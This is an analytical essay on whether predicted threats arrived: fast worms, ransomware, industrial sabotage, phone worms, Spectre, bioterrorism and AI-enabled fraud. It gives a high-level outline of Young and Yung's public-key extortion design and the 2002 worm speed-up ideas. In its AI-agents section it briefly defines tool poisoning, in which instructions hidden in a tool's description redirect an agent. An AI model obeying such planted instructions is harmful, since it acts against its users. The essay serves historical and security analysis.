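A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. On 19 July 2001 the Code Red worm infected more than 359,000 machines, and researchers started asking how much faster a worm could spread. Science News reported that Nicholas Weaver, a graduate student at Berkeley, had described a "Warhol worm" that could attack every vulnerable machine in about 15 minutes. On 16 August Stuart Staniford, who ran a security company, announced a faster design. *Flash Worms* (Staniford, 2001) put the time at under thirty seconds and described what was likely to arrive "in the next year or two". Few warnings in this field include a date, so this one is easier to check than most.

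The full argument followed in August 2002. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, modelled a worm's growth with an equation long used for epidemics:

da/dt = K · a · (1 − a)

Here *a* is the share of vulnerable machines already infected, *t* is time in hours, and *K* is the number of machines each infected machine can find and infect per hour at the start. Growth is exponential at first and slows as the worm runs out of targets. For Code Red, *K* was about 1.8.

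Besides faster scanning, the paper proposed two main ways to speed up the worm's spread. The attacker could prepare a "hit list" of 10,000 to 50,000 machines likely to be vulnerable, which would avoid a slow start. The copies could also work through the same shuffled list of all internet addresses from different points, so that they spent less time on machines already infected. In a simulation with 300,000 vulnerable machines, faster scanning alone cut the infection time to under an hour, and adding the two techniques cut it to roughly 15 minutes. A simulation is a weak demonstration, but releasing a real worm would have been irresponsible.

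Slammer began to spread on 25 January 2003, 17 months after Staniford's message and within his two-year window. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that it doubled in size every 8.5 seconds and infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It infected at least 75,000 machines, and its traffic caused flight cancellations and put cash machines out of action.

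The 2002 paper correctly forecast how fast a worm could spread, but Slammer reached that speed by a different method. It picked its targets at random instead of using a hit list or a shared list of addresses. It was fast because a single small packet was enough to exploit the flaw in Microsoft's database software. An infected machine could therefore keep sending packets without waiting for replies, whereas Code Red had to wait for them. A defender watching for the hit lists described in the paper would have seen nothing unusual.

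Besides the forecast, there was a more ordinary warning. Weaver, Staniford and colleagues report in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* that Microsoft had released a patch six months before the worm appeared, and that the worm's author borrowed code from a published exploit. Neither the patch nor the forecast did much to protect the machines that the worm infected. Many sites started blocking its traffic within an hour, but by then it had reached nearly every machine it could infect.

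The predicted thirty-second worm never appeared. Slammer took about ten minutes, and no publicly known worm has come close since. Moore and colleagues then wrote that fast worms "should be considered a standard tool in the arsenal of an attacker", a prediction that was also mostly wrong. The Witty worm of March 2004 spread quickly too, and probably started from a prepared set of machines, but such worms then became rare.

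The likely reason is that such fast worms earned their authors nothing. Slammer carried no malicious payload, and *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003) reported very few clues to the identity or motive of the worm's author. Criminals who steal passwords or rent out infected computers need those computers to keep working and their owners not to notice. A worm that brings down the network in ten minutes prevents both. Dark Reading's *Post-Warhol Worms* (2007) listed a worm's survival time, along with its speed, among the things virus writers think about.

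### Encryption for extortion

A real ransomware attack came years before researchers showed how to do one properly. Between 8 and 12 December 1989, somebody posted several thousand floppy disks from London, supposedly containing information about AIDS. According to a dissection in Virus Bulletin (1990), the program on the disks counted how many times the computer restarted, usually to 90, then scrambled the names of the user's files, hid them, and demanded payment for a software "lease". *History and Evolution of Ransomware* (Nikkel, 2021) gives the price as $189, which victims were to send to a post office box in Panama.

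The scheme failed in two ways. The program scrambled the names of files but left their contents alone, and it contained the tables it used for the scrambling. Jim Bates, an analyst, worked out the tables and wrote a free recovery tool. The attacker was also easy to find. Virus Bulletin reported in March 1990 that London police had applied for a warrant to arrest an American, Joseph Popp, for blackmail on 18 January, about six weeks after the first disks went out.

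Young and Yung (1996), in *Cryptovirology*, solved the technical problem. A victim who can examine a malicious program can read any secret key stored in it. Public-key cryptography avoids this by using a pair of keys, where anything locked with the public key can be unlocked only with the private one. The attack then runs as follows:

1. The attacker puts the public key in the virus and keeps the private key.
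2. On each machine, the virus makes up a random session key and encrypts the files with it.
3. The virus encrypts the session key with the public key and shows the result to the victim.
4. The victim sends this result to the attacker along with the ransom.
5. The attacker unlocks the session key and returns it.

The attacker never gives out the private key, and one victim's session key doesn't help the next victim. Young and Yung built a working version for Macintosh computers that took up less than seven kilobytes and finished its attack in 12 seconds. They also saw the importance of electronic money, which hardly anybody had in 1996, though mainly as something to hold for ransom. A virus could encrypt all of a victim's digital cash until the victim handed over half.

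Young and Yung's 2017 essay *Cryptovirology* describes experts who said the method gave an attacker nothing that deleting the hard drive would not, and others who said no victim would ever pay. For years the critics looked right, since criminals tried the method but its use remained a minor crime. By 2006 a family of malware called Gpcode was encrypting files with public keys, though some of the keys were short enough for antivirus analysts to break.

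CryptoLocker changed that in September 2013. Fox-IT's *CryptoLocker ransomware intelligence report* (2014) counted 545,146 infections in nine months and about $3 million in ransom payments. CryptoLocker's design was almost the same as the one from 1996, except that a server generated a new key pair for each victim. Only 1.3% of victims paid, about 7,000 people at an average of a little over $400 each. That was enough to make it a viable business, even though the critics who said nobody would pay were nearly right.

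Payment records only partly support the usual explanation for the 17-year delay, that extortionists had to wait for Bitcoin, which appeared in 2009. Most of CryptoLocker's victims paid through MoneyPak, an American prepaid voucher. Bitcoin payments brought in about $700,000 at the August 2014 exchange rate. Extortionists needed a payment method that was quick, remote and hard to trace, and by 2013 they had more than one. Bitcoin probably mattered more once ransoms grew. Young and Yung mention a Hollywood hospital that paid $17,000 in bitcoin, a sum that would have been awkward to collect in vouchers.

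Fox-IT's report points to two other causes. CryptoLocker's operators installed it on machines they had already infected with Gameover ZeuS, a banking-fraud program, so they did not have to find new victims. By the end of 2013, groups that had specialised in online banking fraud were also moving to less risky crimes, including ransomware, click fraud and cryptocurrency mining. A forecaster in 1996 would have had to predict three developments that did not depend on progress in cryptography: the arrival of untraceable payments, the growth of a market in infected computers, and the declining appeal of banking fraud.

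Once the business worked, others copied it quickly. A similar program called CryptoDefense appeared in February 2014, five months after CryptoLocker. Its developers accidentally left the decryption key on the victim's computer and did not fix the mistake until late May, according to the police chiefs' association IACP. Police began disrupting CryptoLocker on 30 May, but by then the method was in routine use. By 2017, Young and Yung estimated the industry's income at $1 billion a year.

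### Sabotage of industrial equipment

A US presidential commission warned in 1997 that attackers could use computers to damage power and water systems. In an early case in 2000, a disgruntled former contractor in Queensland, Australia, took control of a council's sewage pumps by radio and released hundreds of thousands of litres of raw sewage. The famous Aurora test came later, in March 2007, when engineers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator by sending commands that disconnected it from the grid and reconnected it out of step. The public saw a video of the test that September.

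Stuxnet, a worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, was discovered in June 2010, 33 months after the Aurora video demonstrated this kind of sabotage. That interval mostly reflects how long the attackers stayed hidden. In 2013 the security company Symantec identified an older version that somebody had submitted to a malware-scanning service in November 2007, two months after the video. The attackers had registered its control servers in 2005, so they had started work well before the Aurora test and did not need its results.

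Stuxnet also worked differently from Aurora, by interfering with the centrifuges' valves and speed. No publicly known attacker has destroyed a generator by Aurora's method. The Aurora test counts as a correct prediction if the threat is defined broadly as code breaking machines, but the narrower prediction that attackers would use Aurora's method is still open.

Governments have carried out most later attacks on industrial systems, such as those that cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in December 2015 and December 2016. Such attacks require detailed knowledge of a particular plant, and damaging equipment does not make money. Criminals can get money from the same companies more easily with ordinary ransomware. In May 2021, a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline's office computers led the company to shut down a major American fuel pipeline and pay about $4.4 million, without the attackers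 having to tamper with the pumps.

### Three threats that stalled

In June 2004 antivirus companies received Cabir, a worm whose author wanted to show that phones could infect one another over Bluetooth. It escaped and caused small outbreaks in several countries, and many people expected large ones. In 2009 the network scientist Albert-László Barabási and his colleagues argued that the variety of phone operating systems was limiting the spread of phone viruses. They made the testable prediction that these viruses would become a serious threat once one system was common enough.

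Android went on to run most of the world's smartphones, but the phone-worm epidemics did not come in the expected form. Cabir spread over Bluetooth, which reaches only a few metres, and its victims had to accept the file. Later phones restricted what an app could do to the rest of the system. Criminals found it simpler to trick people into installing fake apps that ran up premium-rate charges or stole bank passwords. FluBot was probably the closest to the predicted worm. It spread widely in 2021 by texting its victims' contacts, but each new victim had to install it by hand.

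The Spectre and Meltdown flaws remain at an earlier stage. Modern processors save time by predicting which instructions will come next and running them in advance. On 3 January 2018, researchers showed that this leaves traces that let one program read another's secrets, and that nearly every computer was affected. Within a month, the testing laboratory AV-TEST had collected more than a hundred files that tried to use the flaws, most of them apparently built from the researchers' code. A working Spectre exploit turned up on a malware-scanning site in 2021, but it seems to have come from a commercial tool for security testers. By 2025 there was still no publicly confirmed case of a criminal or spy using either flaw against a real target.

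Early defence and easier alternatives both help to explain this. Chip and software companies had about six months' private notice and released many of their patches within days of the announcement. An attacker also has to be running code on the victim's machine already, and anyone who can do that usually has easier ways to steal data. But any conclusion is weaker because these attacks leave almost nothing in a computer's ordinary logs, so a careful spy agency could have used them for years without being caught.

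The oldest and vaguest of the six warnings dates from June 1991, when the security writer Winn Schwartau told a committee of the US Congress that the country faced an "electronic Pearl Harbor". In 2012 Leon Panetta, then defence secretary, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that would cause physical destruction and loss of life. Thirty-five years after Schwartau's testimony, no known cyberattack on the United States fits Panetta's description.

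It would not be quite fair to score this warning as a false alarm, because it had no deadline and did not define the threat precisely. In June 2017, Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a destructive program, in Ukraine. It spread around the world and did damage that the White House put at about $10 billion. That would fit a prediction of enormous economic harm, but not one of mass deaths.

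Lack of motive best explains why nothing worse has happened. The governments most capable of such an attack can expect retaliation. In peacetime they get more from quiet access to American networks, which they can use for spying or hold in reserve for a war, and in a war they would also have missiles. This suggests that the risk depends far more on international politics than on anything a maturity stage measures. The threat could stay at the idea stage for another thirty years or skip straight to first use in a crisis.

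### Did the stages come in order?

The table splits some threats in two because the dates depend on how broadly one defines the threat. Each lag is the time from the public demonstration to the first known use.

| Threat | Predicted | Demonstrated | First known use | Routine use | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm that infects most targets in about 15 minutes | August 2001 | August 2002, in simulation | January 2003 | Not clearly | 5 months |
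| Worm that does so in 30 seconds | August 2001 | No | None known | No | None |
| Extortion by scrambling files, any method | Unclear | 1996 | December 1989 | Early 2014 | About −6 years |
| Extortion by encryption with public keys | 1996 | 1996 | By 2006 | Early 2014 | About 10 years |
| Remote sabotage of industrial equipment | By 1997 | 2007 | 2000 | Debatable | About −7 years |
| Sabotage by purpose-built malware | By 1997 | September 2007 | Found June 2010, in existence by November 2007 | Debatable | 33 months as recorded, perhaps negative |
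| Worms that spread between phones | 2004 | June 2004 | 2004, small outbreaks | No large epidemic as predicted | Months |
| Theft of data through Spectre or Meltdown | January 2018 | January 2018 | None confirmed by 2025 | No | Over 7 years so far |
| "Electronic Pearl Harbor" | June 1991 | No | None known | No | None |

The inference that demonstrations come before attacks holds for fast worms, phone worms and public-key extortion. It fails for ransomware and industrial sabotage when they are defined broadly, because crude attacks came years before the demonstrations that made each threat famous. In both cases the early attacker was a lone amateur whose method others did not adopt. The AIDS disk did fail, but an analyst who dismissed the threat of extortion for that reason would have been wrong.

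The lags vary too much to be a basis for planning, ranging from minus seven years to plus ten. No lag can be calculated for two of the threats with no known use, because nobody has demonstrated them. The time from first use to routine use is just as irregular. Public-key extortion took about eight years to become routine, and very fast worms arguably never did.

The threats that spread all had a paying customer or a paying victim. In 1996, it would have been better to ask who would pay than whether the encryption worked. Profit is not a complete guide, though, since Slammer and Stuxnet both happened without making anyone money. A profit motive seems to matter most for whether a threat becomes routine. The first use can come from a government, a vandal or somebody with a grudge, and it is much harder to predict when they will act.

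### A comparison with AI agents

*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares how long it took for somebody to publish guidance or rules for AI agents and two older technologies. The intervals seem to shrink, from about six years for SQL injection, an attack that slips database commands into a website's input boxes, to about four years for connected devices such as cameras and routers, and 14 months for AI agents. These figures do not measure how long attackers took to arrive.

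| Technology | Clock starts | Clock stops | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | First documented, 1998 | OWASP Top 10 list, 2004 | About 6 years |
| Mobile apps | iPhone released, 2007 | OWASP Mobile Top 10, 2014 | About 7 years |
| Connected devices | Mirai attacks, 2016 | Governance measures, 2020 | About 4 years |
| AI agents | Model Context Protocol released, November 2024 | Singapore's framework for agents, January 2026 | 14 months |

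OWASP is a non-profit that publishes lists of the most serious security risks. The Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. The paper covers mobile apps in its longer discussion but not in its three-case summary.

The kinds of event that start and end these intervals vary by threat. For SQL injection, the interval starts with the description of an attack; for mobile apps and AI agents, with the release of a product; and for connected devices, with a wave of real attacks. The threat to connected devices had already reached first use when the interval started, so the four years don't show how long attackers took. The six years for SQL injection are also partly due to OWASP not existing until 2001.

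The comparison is a little fairer when the endpoints match. Zhang and colleagues' timeline shows that OWASP published a list for AI agents in December 2025, 13 months after the protocol's release, compared with six years for SQL injection and seven for mobile apps. This suggests that institutions now respond faster, perhaps because they already have people and procedures for writing such lists, but it doesn't show that attackers act faster. The closest the paper comes to a lag between stages is the time to a demonstration rather than an attack. The first study of "tool poisoning", in which an attacker hides instructions in the description of a tool that an agent reads, appeared five months after the protocol's release.

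The paper acknowledges that the endpoints differ and that the three cases are "not sufficient to support a predictive theory". It does defend one finding, that deployment came first, technical defence second and governance third in every case. That order is plausible but not very surprising, since people rarely write rules for a technology before it exists.

### How memorable cases mislead

The six case histories are all famous, and threats become famous because either the attack or the warning was spectacular. They are poor evidence about ordinary predictions that nobody remembers, and they can't be used to work out what share of predicted threats arrive. The selection could make forecasters look more accurate than they are, as Slammer and CryptoLocker do, or more alarmist, as the electronic Pearl Harbor does.

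The people who tell these histories often have a stake in them. All three researchers who wrote the 2002 worm paper were also on the six-person team that analysed Slammer and noted that it had confirmed their prediction. Much of the story of how experts ignored ransomware comes from Young and Yung, whose warnings those experts ignored. Their dates and measurements are good, but neither pair of papers was written to count its authors' misses.

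A fairer method would be to score every prediction in one old document. The 2002 paper also warned of worms that would hide in the normal traffic of file-sharing networks and could quietly take over ten million computers, and of worms that would find new targets by reading addresses stored on each victim's machine. The 1996 paper described a virus that would split its private key among the machines it infected, so that victims would have to cooperate to get their files back, but CryptoLocker's operators kept the keys on a server. Both papers predicted something important alongside designs that attackers had little reason to use, and a reader at the time would have had trouble telling them apart.

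## Why has the predicted mass-casualty bioterrorism not happened?

In June 2005, US Senator Richard Lugar, who had long worked on securing old Soviet weapons, published a survey of experts on the risk of nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks. It is a fairer test than the famous cyber cases because it is a single old document in which every forecast of an attack has a deadline and a percentage. None of those attacks took place in the ten years it covered. This counts against the survey as a whole, but it is weaker evidence about bioterrorism than it first appears.

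### Two forecasts with deadlines

Lugar (2005), in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, describes sending questionnaires to 132 specialists whose opinions he valued and getting 85 back. He recruited from both the right and the left, included foreigners, and left out officials then serving in the administration. On biology, he asked how likely a major terrorist attack "that inflicts numerous fatalities" was within five years and within ten. The ten-year answers were:

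| Attack within ten years | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion, by terrorists or a government | 20% | 29.2% |
| Major biological terrorist attack | 20% | 32.6% |
| Major chemical terrorist attack | 15% | 30.5% |
| Dirty bomb affecting a major part of a city | 40% | 39.8% |

Three of the four means are well above the medians because a minority of experts gave very high answers. For biological attacks, the answers ran from 0% to 100%. Booker, Baxter and Scouras, of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, reanalysed the survey in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024). On most questions, they found many more answers between 50% and 59% than in the ranges on either side. Most of these were probably exactly 50%, which people often give when they have no idea.

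The second forecast came in December 2008 from a commission set up by Congress and led by former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent. After about six months and more than 250 interviews, the commission wrote that a terrorist attack with a weapon of mass destruction was "more likely than not" somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, "unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency" (quoted in the hearing record, Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *World at Risk*, 2010). The commission thought a biological weapon more likely than a nuclear one. It repeated the forecast in January 2010 with the same deadline, although more than a year of the original five had passed (Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism, 2010).

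The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that the report did not explain where its odds came from, despite being over 100 pages long. It also noted that one of the commissioners, the political scientist Graham Allison, had made similar forecasts before. In 1995 he expected nuclear terrorism against American targets by the end of the decade, and in 2004 he gave it better than even odds over the next ten years. Allison is also on Lugar's list of respondents, so the survey and the commission were not entirely independent.

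### How surprising was a quiet decade?

Suppose the four risks in the survey were independent of each other. The chance of getting through the decade without any of the attacks is then the product of the chances of avoiding each one:

0.708 × 0.674 × 0.695 × 0.60 ≈ 0.20

The survey's mean estimates imply about a one-in-five chance of a decade without an attack, and its medians imply about one in three. Lugar warned that the risks were not independent and put the combined ten-year risk at "as much as 70%", which leaves at least a 30% chance of no attack. Booker and colleagues could not work out how he got the 70% figure.

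The risks are linked, because a rich and capable terrorist group, or the collapse of a government with large stockpiles, would raise several of them at once. If they were linked as strongly as possible, the chance of a quiet decade would be 60%, set by the dirty bomb alone. The one-in-five figure therefore probably makes the experts' forecasts look worse than they were.

An imaginary sceptic who gave each attack a 2% chance would have put the probability of a quiet decade at 92%. Someone who began equally confident in the sceptic and in the survey's means should, after the quiet decade, be about 82% confident in the sceptic. That is a substantial shift, but it leaves the experts nearly a one-in-five chance of having been right. The absence of biological attacks alone is much weaker evidence against the experts. The sceptic gave that outcome a 98% probability and the experts gave it 67%, so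 the same reader should end up only 59% confident in the sceptic.

Brier scores give a similar result. The four means average 0.11, which is better than the 0.25 for answering 50% throughout but much worse than the 0.01 for answering 10% throughout. Only the forecasters who answered 100% were proved wrong outright by the end of the decade.

### What the reanalysis adds

Booker and colleagues are harder on the experts. One of their tables takes each range of answers in the survey and calculates how likely it made a run of periods with no attack. If *p* is the chance of an attack in one period, the chance of none in *n* periods is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Some of the results for the five-year questions are:

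| Expert's five-year answer | No attack in 5 years | No attack in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 81% |
| 15% | 85% | 52% |
| 25% | 75% | 32% |
| 35% | 65% | 18% |
| 55% | 45% | 4% |

The table doesn't quite support their conclusion that, if the experts had been good forecasters, the vast majority would have answered 10% or less. An expert who answered 15% still left a better than even chance of twenty years without an attack, and the survey's questions about attacks covered only the first ten of those years.

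A second table treats the survey's means as average attack rates, using the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare events. With a rate of λ per period, the chance of no attack in *n* periods is e^(−λ*n*). For biological attacks, the five-year mean of 19.7% gives about a 55% chance of no attack in fifteen years, and the ten-year mean gives a 72% chance of none in ten. (Two other entries appear to be errors, since the table has 82% for both chemical and radiological attacks over ten years, where the formula gives 74% and 67%.) The five-year results are all near 50%, and an outcome that was given a 55% chance is very little evidence against the forecast when it occurs. The reanalysis nevertheless concludes from these results that the experts did no better than a coin flip.

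In the same table, only experts who answered exactly 0% count as correct, and about 1% of them did so for a biological attack within ten years. By that standard, a careful expert who said 3% was wrong. Booker and colleagues offer a calculation that is a better guide, though they intend it only as an illustration. They take the spread of answers as a starting belief and update it on the absence of attacks, which lowers the average ten-year estimate for a nuclear attack from 29.2% to 23.2%.

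Their most damaging finding is that most later documents citing the survey did not question it, although Lugar had written that it was "not meant to be a scientific poll". Of 119 such documents, only 14 explicitly criticised its methods or results, and another 15 voiced some doubt but used the numbers anyway. The answers behind the 32.6% figure ranged from 0% to 100%, but only 14 of the 94 documents that quoted specific values mentioned how widely the answers varied.

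### Did the commission's forecast fail?

The commission's forecast is harder to judge because it was loosely worded. Commissioner Henry Sokolski said it rested on a government estimate in which the attack might be a "single letter bomb that might kill one or several people", according to the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings*. Graham answered the general criticism by pointing to the anthrax letters of 2001, which had killed five people but cost the government and the economy billions of dollars.

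In April 2013, eight months before the deadline, somebody mailed letters containing the poison ricin to President Obama and a senator, but nobody died. The forecast very nearly came true, or perhaps did, on the loosest reading of "weapon of mass destruction", but nothing close to what most of the public surely understood from the headlines happened. The worst chemical attack of those years, with sarin near Damascus in August 2013, killed at least hundreds of people. However, *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism* (Leitenberg, 2018) attributes Syria's sarin attacks to its government, so they don't count towards a forecast about terrorists.

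### What attackers and laboratories did

Biological terrorism had reached first use well before either forecast. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, ran what Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls the most extensive non-state biological weapons programme yet unearthed. The cult recruited scientists and had hundreds of millions of dollars from its followers, according to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that in the early 1990s the cult sent trucks to spray a biological agent at targets that included two US naval bases, Narita airport and the Japanese parliament. These attempts failed, but the cult's chemical weapon, sarin, killed 20 people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and the Tokyo subway in 1995.

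Investigators blamed the anthrax letters of autumn 2001 on a scientist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial. Leitenberg accepts that conclusion and considers the case the one real exception in 25 years of failed or trivial efforts. An expert at one of the world's best-equipped laboratories needed neither a terrorist group nor a new technology. The attacker also sent only small quantities, to a handful of politicians and media offices, which does not suggest that he wanted to kill thousands.

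Counts of lesser incidents vary with the definition. *From pandemics to preparedness* gives 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents from 1970 through 2019. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) cites a list of 42 incidents between 1972 and 2014, and notes that such lists include hoaxes and threats. Of those 42, only the anthrax letters killed anyone.

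Researchers synthesised poliovirus in 2002, reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus in 2005, and published the synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, in 2018. These milestones sounded alarming, and on the four-stage scale they are demonstrations, at least of a capability that an attacker might want. But no publicly known attacker has used a synthesised virus in the 24 years since the first of them. Aum and the anthrax mailer attacked earlier and used agents that governments had studied for decades. In this field, the demonstrations gave no warning of the attacks that took place and led to no known new ones.

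### Can the skill be written down?

The most common explanation for Aum's failure is that biology requires practical skill that nobody can learn from reading. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) draws on interviews with former members of the cult. Richard Danzig, the former US navy secretary who led the study, said when he presented it that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. The cult's chief biologist was trained in viruses, not bacteria. According to Leitenberg, the cult never had a strain that could cause disease, and its staff were not competent.

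Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar, develops the argument in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. Tacit knowledge, or know-how that people cannot fully put into words, takes several forms. Individuals build up some of it through years of practice, and teams hold some of it jointly and lose it when their members separate. Her main evidence is a Soviet plant in Kazakhstan that received full written instructions for producing an anthrax weapon designed elsewhere. The plant still took five years, and its staff made progress only after the designers came to work beside them. She adds that since the 1980s people have predicted that each new technology, from DNA synthesis to CRISPR and now AI, would make this expertise unnecessary.

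Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think tacit knowledge is overrated as a barrier. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and argue that much of what experts call tacit can be put into words. They also questioned three 2024 AI models about a demanding virology task and judged the guidance accurate.

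Neither side's historical case closely fits a small terrorist group. The Soviet plant was meant to produce a weapon on an industrial scale, so a smaller attack would probably take less than its five years. The Norwegian made explosives, and Danzig considers chemistry easier than working with living organisms. Accurate answers from a model also don't show that a beginner could act on them, which researchers have since tested in controlled trials. Still, the sceptics' track record deserves some weight, because people have predicted the end of the skill barrier for about forty years and no terrorist has yet shown that it is gone.

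### Organisation, motive and easier weapons

A weapons programme needs skill, but it also has to coordinate people who are hiding from the police. Aum's leaders exaggerated the progress of their pet projects to please the cult's founder, so the people in charge didn't know which projects were failing. Japanese police were "remarkably lax", in the Danzig report's words, yet their occasional interest made the cult shelve its programmes several times. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that secrecy generally makes it harder for a team to learn.

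Official threat assessments tended to leave all this out. Leitenberg says that US government models covered millions of variations in wind speed, temperature and humidity, but assumed a high-quality weapon and did not consider who could make one. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation made a similar complaint about the tabletop exercises behind many warnings in its February 2010 response to the Graham-Talent commission. This may help explain why the forecasts were so high, since an expert who starts from a finished weapon skips the steps at which real groups failed.

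Motive probably removes even more potential attackers than skill does. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year, as Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out, yet the anthrax letters remain the deadliest biological attack in its modern history. At that rate, up to 250,000 people would gain advanced training over 25 years. If even one in ten thousand of them had wanted to cause an epidemic, there would have been about 25 would-be attackers, and the public record shows nothing of the kind. Some groups, including Aum, have wanted to kill on a huge scale but lacked the ability. An attack requires both motive and ability, and the two seem to coincide very rarely.

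People who want to kill also have simpler options than biological weapons. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons by Violent Non-State Actors* recorded 565 events from 1990 through 2020, of which 434 involved chemical agents and 123 biological ones. Even chemical weapons have mostly disappointed the people who used them. In 2015 Islamic State became the first non-state group since Aum known to have made a chemical warfare agent, sulphur mustard, while it controlled a large city and had a substantial income. Leitenberg found no reported deaths from it. Bombs, guns and vehicles have killed far more people because they are simpler to use, which is also why criminals preferred ordinary ransomware to sabotaging pumps.

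### Did prevention work?

Forecasters can defend their predictions by arguing that governments acted on the warnings. Governments did spend money. Leitenberg (2005), in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat*, counted almost $30 billion in federal appropriations within four years, "in the absence of virtually any threat analysis".

Al-Qaeda's anthrax project in Afghanistan is the best candidate for a prevented attack. Former Senator Jim Talent (2015) told Congress that the American invasion of 2001 "derailed" it. He described the man in charge as a former Malaysian army officer who had trained in microbiology at a Californian university. Leitenberg, apparently describing the same man, says he had a bachelor's degree and had done blood and urine tests in the army, and that he achieved nothing and never had a dangerous strain. If Leitenberg is right, the invasion stopped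 a project that had made no progress, though a few more years and a better recruit might have changed that.

The commission can't easily claim that the world met its condition of decisive and urgent action. In its January 2010 report card, it gave the US government an F for preparedness to respond to a biological attack, although some of its other grades were quite high. Five years later, Talent feared that preparedness had declined in most areas. He also argued that good preparation can deter an attack, because terrorists have less reason to choose a weapon that would no longer kill many people. That is plausible, but by his own account the preparation was poor, so such deterrence can't explain much of the absence of mass-casualty attacks.

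### How much can twenty quiet years show?

Danzig compared the danger from violent cults to Russian roulette, because most turn out to be harmless but eventually one does not. On this view, the years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about whether one is coming.

The arithmetic largely supports him. If the risk had matched the survey's mean estimate of 32.6% per decade, there would still have been a 45% chance of no major biological attack in two decades. With the median estimate of 20%, the chance would have been 64%. Twenty years without an attack are hard to reconcile only with an annual risk above about 14%. If the annual risk were 1%, there would be about a four in five chance of no attack in twenty years. For an attack that would kill 100,000 people, a 1% annual risk still means 1,000 expected deaths a year.

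Millett and Snyder-Beattie extend this reasoning with a power law, a pattern in which large events are rarer than small ones by a constant ratio. In past work on chemical and biological terrorism, attacks that killed ten times as many people were about a third as likely, so each larger class of attack contributes about three times as many expected deaths as the class below it. Most of the expected harm therefore comes from attacks that nobody has yet seen. They call their estimates rough guesses, and one of their assumptions looks too high. The calculation requires about one attack a year that kills at least one person, but only one of the 42 terrorist incidents they cite killed anyone. Using that rate would cut their estimate for terrorism to about a fortieth, though rare events would still dominate the total.

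One problem with this argument is that if no realistic period without an attack can count against a forecast, the forecast is nearly untestable. Someone who is wrong about the risk could keep repeating it for a lifetime.

The number of serious attempts is better evidence than the absence of a catastrophe, because failures should be much more common than successes. If one serious attempt in twenty leads to mass casualties, the survey's mean estimate of a 32.6% risk per decade implies about 16 serious attempts in twenty years. Bleek knows of only two non-state efforts to make and spread biological weapons as an aerosol or to use anthrax. These were Aum's and the anthrax mailer's, and both predate the survey. Leitenberg recalls two American officials telling him around 2008 that several terrorist groups were interested in biological weapons. Ten years later, he knew of none that had emerged.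 Some attempts have surely stayed secret, as Aum's did until the police raided the cult in 1995, but a dozen or more hidden programmes seem unlikely. The survey's mean was therefore probably too high, and its median quite possibly was too.

This evidence comes from people working with the tools and training of their own time, so it would be much less useful if the work came to require less skill. Leitenberg advises watching for groups that look for pathogens or recruit qualified professionals. An analyst who tracked only published laboratory milestones would have missed both signs in Aum's case.

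## Did AI-enabled fraud and fake media arrive as forecast?

Forecasts are easier to test on fraud than on bioterrorism, because fraud attempts are cheap and victims report them in large numbers. There is also a well-known forecast to check. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) described 19 ways criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse AI. Its 26 authors came from universities, think tanks, security firms and OpenAI, and it drew on a 2017 workshop in Oxford.

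They considered only technology that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or that was plausible within five years. February 2023 is therefore a reasonable deadline. But they gave no probabilities and wrote that the scenarios were "not intended to be definitive forecasts", so a scenario that had not happened by then is not strictly an error.

### Scoring the 2018 scenarios

Seven of the 19 scenarios concern hacking or attacks on AI systems. The table covers most of the others, along with voice cloning, which the report predicted but did not list separately. A threat is on time if its first known use fell between February 2018 and February 2023, late if it came afterwards, and early if it was already in use when the report appeared.

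| Threat | Earliest good evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation by cloned voice | Fraud against a British energy firm, March 2019 | On time |
| Impersonation by video | Fake job applicants by June 2022; $25 million fraud in January 2024 | On time, but the first famous fraud was late |
| Tailored phishing written by AI | Criminal chatbots on sale by July 2023 | Probably late |
| Highly realistic fake recordings of leaders | Crude video of Ukraine's president, March 2022; convincing audio in Slovakia, September 2023 | Late |
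| Fake online supporters | Accounts with AI-generated faces, December 2019 | On time, in part |
| Flooding the internet with machine-made text | Content farms, 2023 | Late |
| Personalised disinformation for swing voters | No clear case | Not yet |
| Automated surveillance to suppress dissent | Xinjiang, before the report | Early |
| Terrorist attacks with autonomous drones, vehicles or robots | None known by the deadline | Not yet |

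Two more political scenarios can't be scored because they are too hard to observe from outside. One is using AI to find influential people worth manipulating, and the other is skewing what platforms recommend.

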